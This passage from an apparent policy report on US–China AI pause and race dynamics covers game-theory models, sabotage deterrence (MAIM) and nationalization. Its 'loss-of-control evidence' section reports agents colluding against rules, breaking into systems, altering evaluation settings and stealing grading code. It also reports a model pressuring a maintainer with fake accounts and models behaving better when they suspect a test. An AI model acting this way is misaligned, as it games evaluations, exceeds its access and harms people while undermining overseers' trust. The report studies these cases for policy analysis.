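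Sheehan also thinks China's leaders see AI mainly as a tool for many industries. Leaders who do not expect AI to decide who rules the world would give up less by pausing, but they would also see less reason to pause. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, by contrast, thinks Chinese companies take artificial general intelligence more seriously than most people believe. He says their laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can use American solutions to alignment and security problems. If so, they might see little need to slow down because of problems they expect American companies to solve.

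These reports do not show whether China would cheat, which may depend on how useful cheating would be. China's shortage of chips makes a large secret project harder, although better algorithms are steadily reducing the number of chips needed for a given result. The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention, but biological weapons take much less equipment to make than a frontier AI model does today.

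### Whether the leader could slow down alone

American companies might be able to slow down without being overtaken. *America First*, written after the July 2026 open letter from AI workers, starts from two claims that American officials and executives often make: that China would pull ahead if the United States slowed down, and that Chinese laboratories keep up by copying American models. If the second is true, slowing frontier development in the United States would slow China too, and no treaty would be necessary.

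Amodei's rule that companies can slow down by only as much as their lead is too strict if Chinese progress depends heavily on American models. Suppose an American company stops development when a Chinese developer is six months behind. If the Chinese developer could advance at the normal speed with nobody to copy, it would catch up in six months. At half that speed it would take 12 months, and at a quarter it would take 24.

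The example leaves out that a follower can keep copying existing models during the pause, so it would close the first part of the gap quickly and slow down only near the frontier. Followers might also learn to advance on their own. *America First* acknowledges that Chinese laboratories have pioneered techniques that American ones now use, and calls its own argument speculation. Nobody yet has a reliable figure for how much of each foreign release depends on American models, and the paper proposes that researchers measure it.

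A rival's lag may also matter less as models become more capable. In *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a discussion published by Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, a speaker says that those who copy models by distillation stay behind, but that once models pass certain thresholds, a country six to nine months behind can still do dangerous things. A late pause would probably come near such a threshold. The United States might stay ahead and still face a rival whose models could break into the American power grid.

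*America First* also suggests that laboratories could slow their public releases while continuing internal research, which would leave Chinese companies with less to copy. A defense establishment might like this idea, since the armed forces could keep using the unreleased models. But it would delay only public access and give researchers no extra time to make the strongest systems safe.

### Whether losing is worse

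In a 2025 ChinaTalk interview, Amodei called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct". He expected both countries to keep going unless they saw very strong evidence of danger. By September 2026 he thought the danger was serious enough to justify a slowdown, but he had not changed his mind about China. He wrote that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that even if they avoided them, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

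Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds an inconsistency in Amodei's writing. When Amodei writes about safety, he warns that AI may escape human control. When he writes about China, he assumes that the same systems will obey the Chinese government. If nobody can control the systems, neither country really wins by building them first. Someone who thinks loss of control is likely should therefore put less weight on who wins.

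Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI policy official, separates two races that officials tend to merge. Beall (2025) told Congress that the United States is in a familiar race with China for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage, and also in an unprecedented race toward superintelligence. Falling behind in the first would mean lost sales, weaker armed forces and less influence. Countries have recovered from losses like these. Using the urgency of the first race to justify the second does not show that losing is worse than a catastrophe neither side could undo.

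Some defense officials oppose a pause because they doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe. TNW's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026) reported on September 10 that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had dismissed a former Anthropic researcher's warning that AI could kill everyone by 2030 as "fear of change". An official with this view can rank extinction as the worst possible outcome and still oppose a pause, because he sees almost no chance of it happening. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, replied that runaway AI could damage the Pentagon's systems as easily as anyone else's.

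### A model of the choice

A simple calculation shows how these disagreements are related. Suppose a state is deciding whether to join a pause with one rival. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

- L is the loss if the rival wins, and G is the gain if the state itself wins.
- C is the loss from a catastrophe that hits everyone.
- q is the chance that the rival successfully cheats on a pause.
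- u and w are the chances that the state or the rival wins an open race, and r is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe.

If the state pauses, it risks losing to a cheat, and it gives up its own chance of winning. If it races, it risks losing openly and risks catastrophe. It should accept the pause when

qL + uG < wL + rC

Suppose that L and C are both 100, G is 50, q is 0.1, u is 0.4 and w is 0.2. The expected loss from pausing is 10 + 20 = 30. The expected loss from racing is 20 + 100r, so the state accepts a pause once r, the risk of catastrophe, exceeds 0.10. If q, the chance of successful cheating, rises to 0.3, the expected loss from pausing is 50 and the state accepts only when r exceeds 0.30.

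A state that only wants to avoid losing has a G of zero. With q back at 0.1, its expected loss is 10 if it pauses and at least 20 if it races, so it accepts a pause even if it thinks AI is perfectly safe. Fear of a rival alone is therefore a reason to pause whenever the rival is less likely to win by cheating than by racing. A state that refuses in that situation must also want to win.

Officials rarely separate these motives in public. A government that says "We cannot lose this race" could want only safety from China or could also want to dominate it, and it should respond to the same offer differently in each case.

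### What changes when the pause is late

As AI gets closer to a decisive advantage, L and G both rise, because the loser suffers more and the winner gains more. The chance of successful cheating probably rises too, since a secret project has less left to do, though better inspections could lower it. The risk of catastrophe may also grow as the systems become more capable, and officials will have better evidence of it, but their decisions depend on how large they believe the risk is.

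As a state pulls ahead, its u rises and its w falls, so racing looks better to it just as its rival starts to want a pause. The table applies the formula to several cases, with C fixed at 100. Since the three outcomes of a race are mutually exclusive, r cannot exceed 1 − u − w.

| Case | q | u | w | L | G | Accepts if r is above | Highest possible r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early pause, small stakes | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 40 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
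| Late pause, clear leader | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 100 | 80 | 0.68, so never | 0.3 |
| Late pause, the side that trails | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 100 | 80 | Any risk | 0.3 |
| Late pause, close race, easy cheating | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 100 | 80 | 0.21, so never | 0.1 |
| Late pause, close race, hard cheating | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 100 | 80 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The two close races differ only in q, but the state refuses any pause in one and accepts a pause at almost any risk in the other. Opponents of a pause often cite a close rival as the reason to keep going, but in the model a close rival also makes racing less attractive, because the state is more likely to lose. A close rival rules out a pause only if cheating is easy, so the means of detecting cheating matter a great deal.

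The clear leader is the hardest to bring into an agreement because, at any level of risk, it refuses even though its rival would accept. This is a problem for Anthropic's view that a large lead makes cooperation more likely, unless the leader can gain something from an agreement that it would not get by winning.

The model treats a pause as permanent, but a government that expects to resume in two years only delays its gain, which makes G smaller. It gives no value to safety research during the pause. It treats the state as one decision-maker, but a defense establishment may value a military lead more than the president or the public does. Finally, it treats the risk of catastrophe as fixed, though that risk probably depends on how hard the two sides race.

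### How a close race raises the risk

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman took up this last point in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest skill minus care. The chance that the winner's AI causes no disaster equals the level of care the winning team chose.

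A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

With two teams that know each other's skill, the answer is short. Suppose the leader is ahead by d and takes care s. The follower can overtake it by taking slightly less care than s − d, which is worth about s − d to the follower. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It has no reason to overtake as long as

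s − d ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ d/e

The leader can therefore choose a care level of at most d/e, and the chance of disaster is 1 − d/e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the chance is 80 percent. With the same lead and enmity of 0.4, it is 50 percent, and with enmity of 0.2 or less the leader can be completely careful.

When enmity (e) is 1, the leader can take exactly as much care as its lead allows, which is close to Amodei's rule for slowing down. Tighter export controls would raise d. Governments could also lower e by making defeat less frightening, for instance with credible promises about how the winner would behave, but this has received much less attention in the American proposals.

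Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows with the number of teams, and with how much the teams know about their own and each other's abilities. The teams in their model can't agree to stop, so the result about information is not direct evidence against inspections during a pause. It does suggest that governments without an agreement should be careful about publishing exact estimates of who is ahead.

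The model is a drastic simplification, since real developers don't know exactly how much they give up by being careful, and some safety work makes their products better. But it is plausible that developers take less care when a race is close, and Anthropic describes the same pressure when it warns against a neck-and-neck race. This complicates the argument against a pause, because the closer the rival is, the more a state has to fear being overtaken and the more dangerous it is to carry on.

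## The case that racing for decisive advantage defeats itself

A government that races for decisive strategic advantage expects to be safer if it wins. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman dispute this in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept what supporters of a race believe about whether superintelligence is possible and how powerful it would be, then ask how rival governments would act if they believed it too.

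### The Manhattan Trap

The argument for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. If the technology isn't decisive, there is little to win, and if rivals don't understand its importance, nobody else is racing.

The advantage also has to arrive suddenly, or rivals could step in once they saw where the leader was heading.

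A rival that accepts both premises would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It would have to act before the project succeeded, because afterwards it could no longer threaten retaliation. It might choose a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike, hoping that the United States would also want to avoid nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman consider three conditions under which the United States could race without this danger, and find problems with each.

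- Rivals might not understand what superintelligence means. But then the United States has no reason to hurry.
- The project might stay secret. This is unlikely, because rivals could notice its energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of its researchers.
- Rivals might expect to win the race themselves. But then the race is very close, and the leader has none of the spare time for safety work that Aschenbrenner hopes a lead would provide.

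Spying makes the problem worse. If rivals can steal the project's models and research, as Soviet spies stole secrets from the original Manhattan Project, the lead disappears, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack.

If the leader finishes the race without a war, it will have a system that can defeat any army, including its own. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control of such a system, but they argue that if AI does confer a decisive advantage, losing control is both more dangerous and more likely. A sudden jump in ability would give engineers little time to adapt their methods of control, and competition would draw money and staff away from that work.

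Even a system that obeys its operators could damage the country that built it. The company, project director or security agency in charge would have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier. A fast, secret project would also leave legislators and the public little chance to decide who should control the result. Winning the race might therefore end the winner's own democracy, even though supporters of a race often say that it would protect democracy from authoritarian rivals.

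This argument only works against people who accept both premises. Most of the Pentagon officials who oppose a slowdown want faster targeting or better hacking tools, and they can reply that nobody would start a war over those. The argument is much stronger against Aschenbrenner, who expects a decisive advantage. It also applies to a late pause, because by then officials who want to continue would find it hard to deny that they were seeking a decisive advantage.

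### A trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman think an AI race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. People who think a race is inevitable often compare it to a prisoner's dilemma instead.

They illustrate this with made-up payoffs. If both states hold back, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so a state should hold back when p is above one in nine, or about 11 percent. With payoffs like these, inspections could miss many violations and still be worth having.

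The result depends on the lone racer's payoff of 2. Katzke and Futerman set it so low because they expect the lone racer to face war, loss of control or the end of its own democracy. A government that is confident it can avoid all three might value winning at 12, which is more than it gets from mutual restraint, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma again. The payoff model for a late pause, in which a clear leader refused any agreement, depends on the same disagreement about the value of winning.

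They also give an example in which a state that cares only about survival would still build superintelligence. The United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, and thinks this would be just as bad. The example assumes that America's decision has no effect on China's, which an agreement would try to change.

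### Why a rising power's promises are hard to believe

The leading state could try to avoid an attack by promising not to misuse its advantage, but such promises often fail. War destroys things that both sides want, so there is almost always a settlement that would leave both better off than war would. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell argues that states sometimes fight anyway because they can't commit to keeping the settlement.

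Suppose two equally strong states share something worth 1 unit a year, and a war would permanently destroy 20 percent of it. Next year, one state's chance of winning a war will rise from 50 to 90 percent.

- If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 a year.
- If it waits, the rising state can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from a war and will accept nothing less. That leaves the declining state 0.28.

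The declining state therefore attacks, although an even split would give each side 0.50. The rising state would promise an even split today, but next year it will have good reason to demand more, and no court can enforce the promise. Better information would not prevent this war, because neither side has misunderstood the other.

For states that care enough about the long run, Powell's model predicts a preventive war when

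Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the rise in the other side's chance of winning and d is the share that war destroys. In the example, 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is more than 0.2.

The same formula gives nuclear powers a reason not to attack each other. Δ can't be more than 1, so a state never attacks if it expects the war to destroy more than half of what is at stake. If the two sides start equal, Δ is at most 0.5 and the limit is a third. A full nuclear exchange would probably exceed both limits. Preventive action becomes tempting when leaders think they can keep it small, for example by sabotaging a data center. It is also tempting to leaders who regard foreign domination as worse than ruin. The limits don't apply to them, because the model treats total defeat and total destruction as equally bad.

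Powell's rising state gets stronger whatever it does, as a country with a fast-growing economy might, but governments choose whether to build superintelligence. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro's summary of an article written with Alexandre Debs, covers power shifts that come from military investment. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, a state doesn't invest because it knows they would attack, so peace holds. War requires uncertainty about whether the other side is investing. By this reasoning, openness about AI projects could prevent both a race and a war, provided that rivals could stop a project once they saw it.

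### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose relying on that threat. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If any state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project.

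A rival might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly attack a data center's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb it. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers already face this threat of sabotage from each other, because large data centers are easy to find and disrupt. They want governments to make the standoff more stable by telling each other which steps they would take, building data centers far from cities and allowing some inspection.

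*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary moratorium because nothing would stop a state from breaking it. It also rejects an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, because rivals would see it coming and act before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman also oppose such a project, but they want a treaty rather than deterrence by threat of sabotage, which the paper calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If MAIM worked, it would amount to a pause near the point of decisive advantage, enforced by foreign hackers.

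Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that MAIM would work, arguing in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it differs from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can retaliate afterwards. Under MAIM, a government has to decide that a rival's research has become intolerable and attack before that research produces its result.

#### Detecting progress

Satellites can see a data center and roughly how much power it uses, but not what its computers are doing or whether its algorithms have improved. *Refining MAIM*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt, identifies MAIM's central assumption as the claim that rivals can monitor dangerous progress and interrupt it in time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that nobody can count AI the way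 they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong.

Defenders of MAIM can reply that a frontier project employs many people, some of whom spies can recruit. Rivals also don't need complete information if they are willing to act on suspicion. But the more willing they are, the more likely they are to attack a harmless project.

#### Drawing the red line

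Rivals also have to agree, at least roughly, on what justifies sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney question whether any state could get far enough ahead to dominate, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a lead of months could turn into dominance through "intelligence recursion", their term for AI research that runs without people. The shift to such research from today's, in which people use AI as a tool, is a possible red line for sabotage.

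It would be hard for outsiders to tell when a laboratory had taken people out of its AI research. Even METR, with Anthropic's cooperation and internal data, could only place the company's acceleration within a wide range. A foreign intelligence agency would have worse information about a laboratory that was hiding from it. Companies also hand research over to AI gradually, so there may be no single day when a rival could say that people had left the process.

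#### Striking dispersed facilities

A state that expects sabotage can spread its computing over many sites, put some of it underground and keep copies of its models elsewhere. Bombing a data center destroys chips, but not the researchers' knowledge or a copy of the model on another continent.

Advocates of sabotage can answer that delay is enough. The Stuxnet malware wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009 without ending the nuclear program. If the leading country is only months ahead, losing its largest training sites for half a year could erase its lead. But Iran did not have nuclear weapons, and it rebuilt. A superpower would rebuild too, with better protection. Its rivals would then have to give up or move to more violent attacks. This is why *Against racing to AGI* includes the objection that MAIM becomes dangerously unstable once sabotage stops working, because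 it then rests on threats of missile strikes.

Powell's model suggests another source of instability. If data centers are easier to destroy than to protect, waiting gives a rival the chance to strike first. Both governments may then feel pressure to attack early, even if neither is close to superintelligence.

### How likely a preventive attack is

Patell and Guest report that experts differ dramatically on how likely preventive conflict is, with Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND at the low end. One reason for doubt, for which Rendall and colleagues cite a RAND working paper by Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, is that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. Leaders are also likely to dismiss superintelligence as science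 fiction, and an attack might not end the program.

The history of nuclear weapons mostly supports the skeptics. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964 and decided against it, even though China had no bomb yet.

Rendall and colleagues think war would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. The United States has risked nuclear war over a rival's weapons before, during the Cuban missile crisis. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo warns that China might act against Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips, if it believed American companies using those chips were close to AGI. China could do this without attacking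 the United States. Triolo also expects that uncertainty about who was ahead could lead governments to consider attacks on data centers.

Sarah Kreps draws the opposite lesson from that uncertainty. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, she argues that the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer because it would shorten that period. But speed would also give leaders less time to interpret what they saw, and a government is unlikely to be open about a project it is rushing to finish.

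If Burdette and colleagues are right, racing is less likely to cause a war than Katzke and Futerman fear. But MAIM is then weak too, because nobody stops a project for fear of an unlikely attack. The skeptics' case also depends partly on leaders not taking superintelligence very seriously. They probably would take it seriously by the time of a late pause, so the risk of attack is likely to be higher then than today.

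### Promising not to use the advantage

Karl Mueller, in the same RAND collection, lists three ways to avert attacks on AI projects: protecting the facilities, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring the rival. Threatening to retaliate works poorly against secret sabotage, since the victim may not know who did it. Patell and Guest develop the third approach. They want the United States to show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other countries, even if it could, which they call restraint. Restraint does not require a pause, so it would appeal to a defense establishment that wants to keep building.

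Two problems affect almost everything the United States could offer. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that deters the country today may not deter it once AI has made it far richer and stronger. The second, the type shift problem, is that intentions change. A rival may trust the current president and still worry about the next one, or about how so much power would change either of them. If Beijing thinks there is a 10 percent chance that any given president would exploit a decisive advantage, and the presidents' choices are independent, the chance that at least one of five would do so is about 41 percent.

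#### Tying hands

A government ties its hands when it raises the penalty for breaking a promise. An American president could publicly pledge to respect the sovereignty of China and Russia, so that breaking the pledge would damage the country's reputation. Patell and Guest doubt that this is enough. American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if breaking it seems to benefit them, and a state with overwhelming power has less need for a good reputation abroad.

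Congress could further discourage a first strike by requiring the president to consult it beforehand. The wording would need care. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week, but an attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

#### Sunk costs

A sunk cost is one the government pays now, whatever it does later. In an ordinary crisis it can reveal intentions, because a state that is bluffing may not want to pay for a large mobilization. But it is a poor signal of restraint. A state that secretly plans to dominate its rivals gains even more from not being attacked than a peaceful state does, so it would pay the same cost and wait.

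Patell and Guest see more promise in collateral that the government would lose only if it misbehaved. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control, use them remotely, and lose them if it attacked anyone. But it would be hard to agree on how many chips are enough, and a state with decisive advantage might take them back.

#### Foreclosure guarantees

A foreclosure guarantee removes the option of a disarming attack. Developers might build AI systems that can't help with such an attack or that always refuse to. Engineers might build weapons that fire only in response to aggression. If rivals were sure of the guarantee, they would not need to trust any president not to attack.

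Nobody knows how to make an AI system refuse reliably, and rivals would also have to believe that no secret system existed. Ordinary research could produce new technologies that armies could use without the AI. Each system that helps build its successor would have to pass on the limit, and a system designed to resist changes to that limit could be harder for engineers to correct.

Patell and Guest accept that these measures would probably fail to reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it. Rivals are unlikely to be that certain, so several weak signals together might keep them from attacking. But a government that wanted to prove it had no secret model would have to accept much of the inspection that a pause requires. Restraint also doesn't prevent loss of control, because the American government's promises don't bind an AI system that has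 stopped obeying it.

### The loss-of-control evidence of 2026

When Katzke and Futerman wrote, loss of control was mostly a theoretical concern. The strongest evidence since then comes from the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's August report found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been learning how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI says that on July 19, five agents built on the others' work to run commands on the company's own research computers, where they changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

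Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. Hundreds of agents worked together against their operators' rules to get a better score. Some readers will find it reassuring that the agents weren't trying to take over anything, but it is also concerning that such an ordinary goal was enough. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

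Britain's AI Security Institute also had an incident that month. During a cyber test with internet access and without the usual safeguards, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. When its researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When they asked it separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often.

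That improvement is hard to interpret, because the newer models also said more often that they were being tested, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. In December the institute reported that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report deals with the same difficulty. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do much worse, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would have revealed a higher risk. After seeing examples that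 Anthropic left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's reassurance rests on models being too weak to do serious damage. Models would have improved past that point by the time of a late pause, so officials would need to rely on safeguards, which METR found much less convincing.

### Whether soldiers would see AI as a threat

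There is little sign so far that the incidents have changed minds in the armed forces. The victims were companies and a software volunteer, and the American response came mainly from consumer regulators and a state attorney general. In September, two months after the break-in, the Pentagon's chief technology officer still dismissed warnings about extinction. Defense officials are used to enemies with hostile aims, and agents that cheat on a test look to them more like defective equipment.

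But armed forces take defective equipment seriously when it is dangerous. The United States put coded locks on nuclear weapons so that nobody could fire them without authorization, accepting a small risk that a weapon would fail when needed. An officer who wouldn't tolerate a warhead that might arm itself has a professional reason to worry about software that leaves its assigned network and secretly cooperates with other copies. The Pentagon is also bringing commercial models onto its classified networks, where a break-in would be much harder to treat as a consumer matter.

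The most likely response would be to limit how agents are used. Commanders could keep them off sensitive networks, require a person to approve certain actions, or go back to an older model. None of these measures requires anyone to stop training better models. To support a pause, officials would have to believe that the next model is dangerous even when a competent military operates it, or that a rival's model could escape and cause damage everywhere. American commanders' own rules can't protect them from an escaped rival model, so that danger gives them more reason to want an agreement with China.

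An incident that shows AI is dangerous also shows that it is powerful. If 700 agents can break into companies against orders, a government may wonder what they could do if told to attack. Rendall and colleagues observe that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction underestimate rogue AI but are also less likely to start a preventive war. An alarming incident could therefore make officials more willing both to pause and to sabotage a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that some officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

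Soldiers would also have to know that an AI system was responsible. An attack on a power grid by escaped AI agents might look exactly like a foreign cyberattack, particularly if the agents used stolen accounts or computers in another country. METR worked in peacetime with OpenAI's help, and published its findings about five weeks after the company disclosed the July break-in. During a military crisis, a president might have to decide within hours whether to blame Beijing.

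## Nationalized and government-led AI projects

Officials who come to distrust commercial AI could take control of the companies that build it instead of asking for a pause. A government-led AI project is frontier AI development that a state owns, directs or runs through contracts. Many people call this nationalization, but The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* points out that the term can be misleading because governments can take control by degrees.

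### Four degrees of control

The lightest form of government control leaves the companies private and relies on security rules and procurement contracts. A government can decide who gets a security clearance, how a laboratory protects its model weights and what a supplier has to promise. At the end of September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

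Under compulsion, the company stays private but must legally accept certain orders. In a merged consortium, several laboratories pool their researchers and computing power in one government-directed program. Under full public ownership, the state holds the shares or the assets. "Soft nationalization" often means strong government control without ownership.

| Form | Who owns the laboratory | How the government could stop training | Example |
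|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and contracts | Shareholders | Withhold contracts or ask for a voluntary stop | The September 2026 accord |
| Compulsion | Shareholders | Perhaps by controlling computing power, which is legally untested | The 2026 threat against Anthropic |
| Merged consortium | Companies and the state share control | Direct the program, or stop paying for it | Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal |
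| Full public ownership | The state | Give a direct order | The Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the American bomb program in 1947 |

Real projects mix these forms. The government owned the Manhattan Project's sites, but the University of California ran Los Alamos, and the chemical company DuPont built and ran the Hanford plutonium plant for its costs plus a one-dollar fee. A state that owned an AI laboratory would probably still depend on the people who had worked there before.

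### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War, is the main American law that could force an AI company to work for the government. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that some of the Act's powers let the government demand far more than others.

- Information: the government can require companies to report on what they do. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on this power for its reporting rules.
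- Priority: the government can put its orders ahead of other customers' orders. Defense agencies do this regularly, including for software.
- Compelled contracts: the president can require a capable company to accept a contract and carry it out.
- Allocation: the president can distribute materials, services and facilities on conditions he chooses. Officials rationed copper and aluminum this way during the Korean War. They have rarely used the power since, apart from redirecting medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

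In February 2026, Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to force Anthropic to tailor its model to the military's needs, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026).

If Hegseth only wanted Claude without the contract's restrictions, the government could argue that it was buying the same model on different terms. Anthropic could answer that it does not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone, and that the Act does not clearly oblige companies to supply a new product. Rozenshtein thinks that neither side would be sure to win but that the Act's broad wording on allocation arguably favors the government.

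The government's case would be weaker if Hegseth wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its built-in limits. Retraining looks much more like making a new product, and judges have resisted similar demands. When the FBI tried to make Apple help unlock iPhones in 2015 and 2016, one magistrate judge refused, although the FBI was relying on a weaker law. Anthropic might also have argued that its training choices are constitutionally protected speech.

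Because the Act carries criminal penalties, a company that received such an order would probably comply under protest and ask a court to suspend it. Hegseth never issued one and blacklisted Anthropic instead. The threat of an order can still work, since a company unsure how a court would rule may prefer to settle.

The Act exists to get things made, so it is an awkward tool for a pause. But a president can also use its allocation power to withhold goods. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that a president could reserve so much computing power for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers dispute whether this would work, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. A president who wanted a pause might try to withhold chips from every large training run, including the government's own, but would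 have to argue that stopping promotes the national defense.

Trump said in September 2026 that the Defense Production Act and other existing laws already let the government deal with AI threats, as Phillips (2026) reported in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*. Experts warned that nobody had tested these laws against frontier models. The Act was also due to expire in December unless Congress renewed it, as it has many times before. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defense to subsidize industries they favor.

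### Building to win or building to control

A government can set up a project to beat a rival or to keep a dangerous technology within limits. The purpose affects what counts as success, even if the researchers and buildings would be the same.

| | Built to win | Built to control |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Reaching a capability before the rival | Keeping dangerous capabilities within set limits |
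| Reason to stop | The rival gives up, or the project reaches its goal | Evidence of danger passes a threshold |
| Other developers at home | Suppliers or competitors | Barred from training above the limit |
| Foreign governments | Learn as little as possible | Learn enough to check that the limits hold |

The best-known American proposals are for projects meant to win the race to superintelligence. In "The Project", a chapter of his 2024 essay, Aschenbrenner predicted some form of government AGI program by 2027 or 2028. He argued that no startup could protect superintelligence from Chinese spies, and that a technology this powerful needs a military chain of command rather than a private chief executive. He imagined companies joining more or less voluntarily, through defense contracts or a joint venture, while a few hundred researchers moved to a secure site. He thought that once the United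 States was clearly ahead, it could offer other countries a share of the benefits if they agreed not to build superintelligence themselves.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon to give AI the highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act. Although the commission compared the program to the Manhattan Project, its proposal is closer to generous procurement than to public ownership. The commission did not say what the program should do if it found that AGI was unsafe.

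Hastings-Woodhouse addresses that question without taking a position on whether the United States should centralize AI development. The project in this scenario would probably still aim to reach AGI before America's adversaries, but its leaders would have to be ready to give up the race if they learned that they could not build it safely. The report proposes seven safety features, of which the rules for stopping are the most important for a pause. The others include internal auditors, a team that tracks rivals' progress, and research into verifying international agreements.

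Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once. Keeping it halted would require a written justification within about an hour, then approval from increasingly senior people. The person who carries out the halt would have no contact with the model, so that the model could not talk them out of it. The president could also order a halt, for example during a diplomatic crisis.

The project would also stop by default at four points: before training, after the main training phase, before staff use the model in their own work, and whenever the model is to receive new access. To continue, the technical team would have to present a safety case (a structured, evidence-backed argument that the next step is safe). A civilian board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would then have to approve it by a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that researchers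 may be unable to make a convincing safety case for very advanced models before training them, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary.

One precedent is Toyota, where any worker on the production line can pull a cord to stop it. But a factory that stops for ten minutes loses only that much output, while a project that stops for six months in a close race may lose its lead. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that leaders who fear being overtaken may tolerate some risk of catastrophe when tests are inconclusive. A board can resist this pressure only if the president and Congress keep supporting it after it says no.

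### The left's case for public ownership

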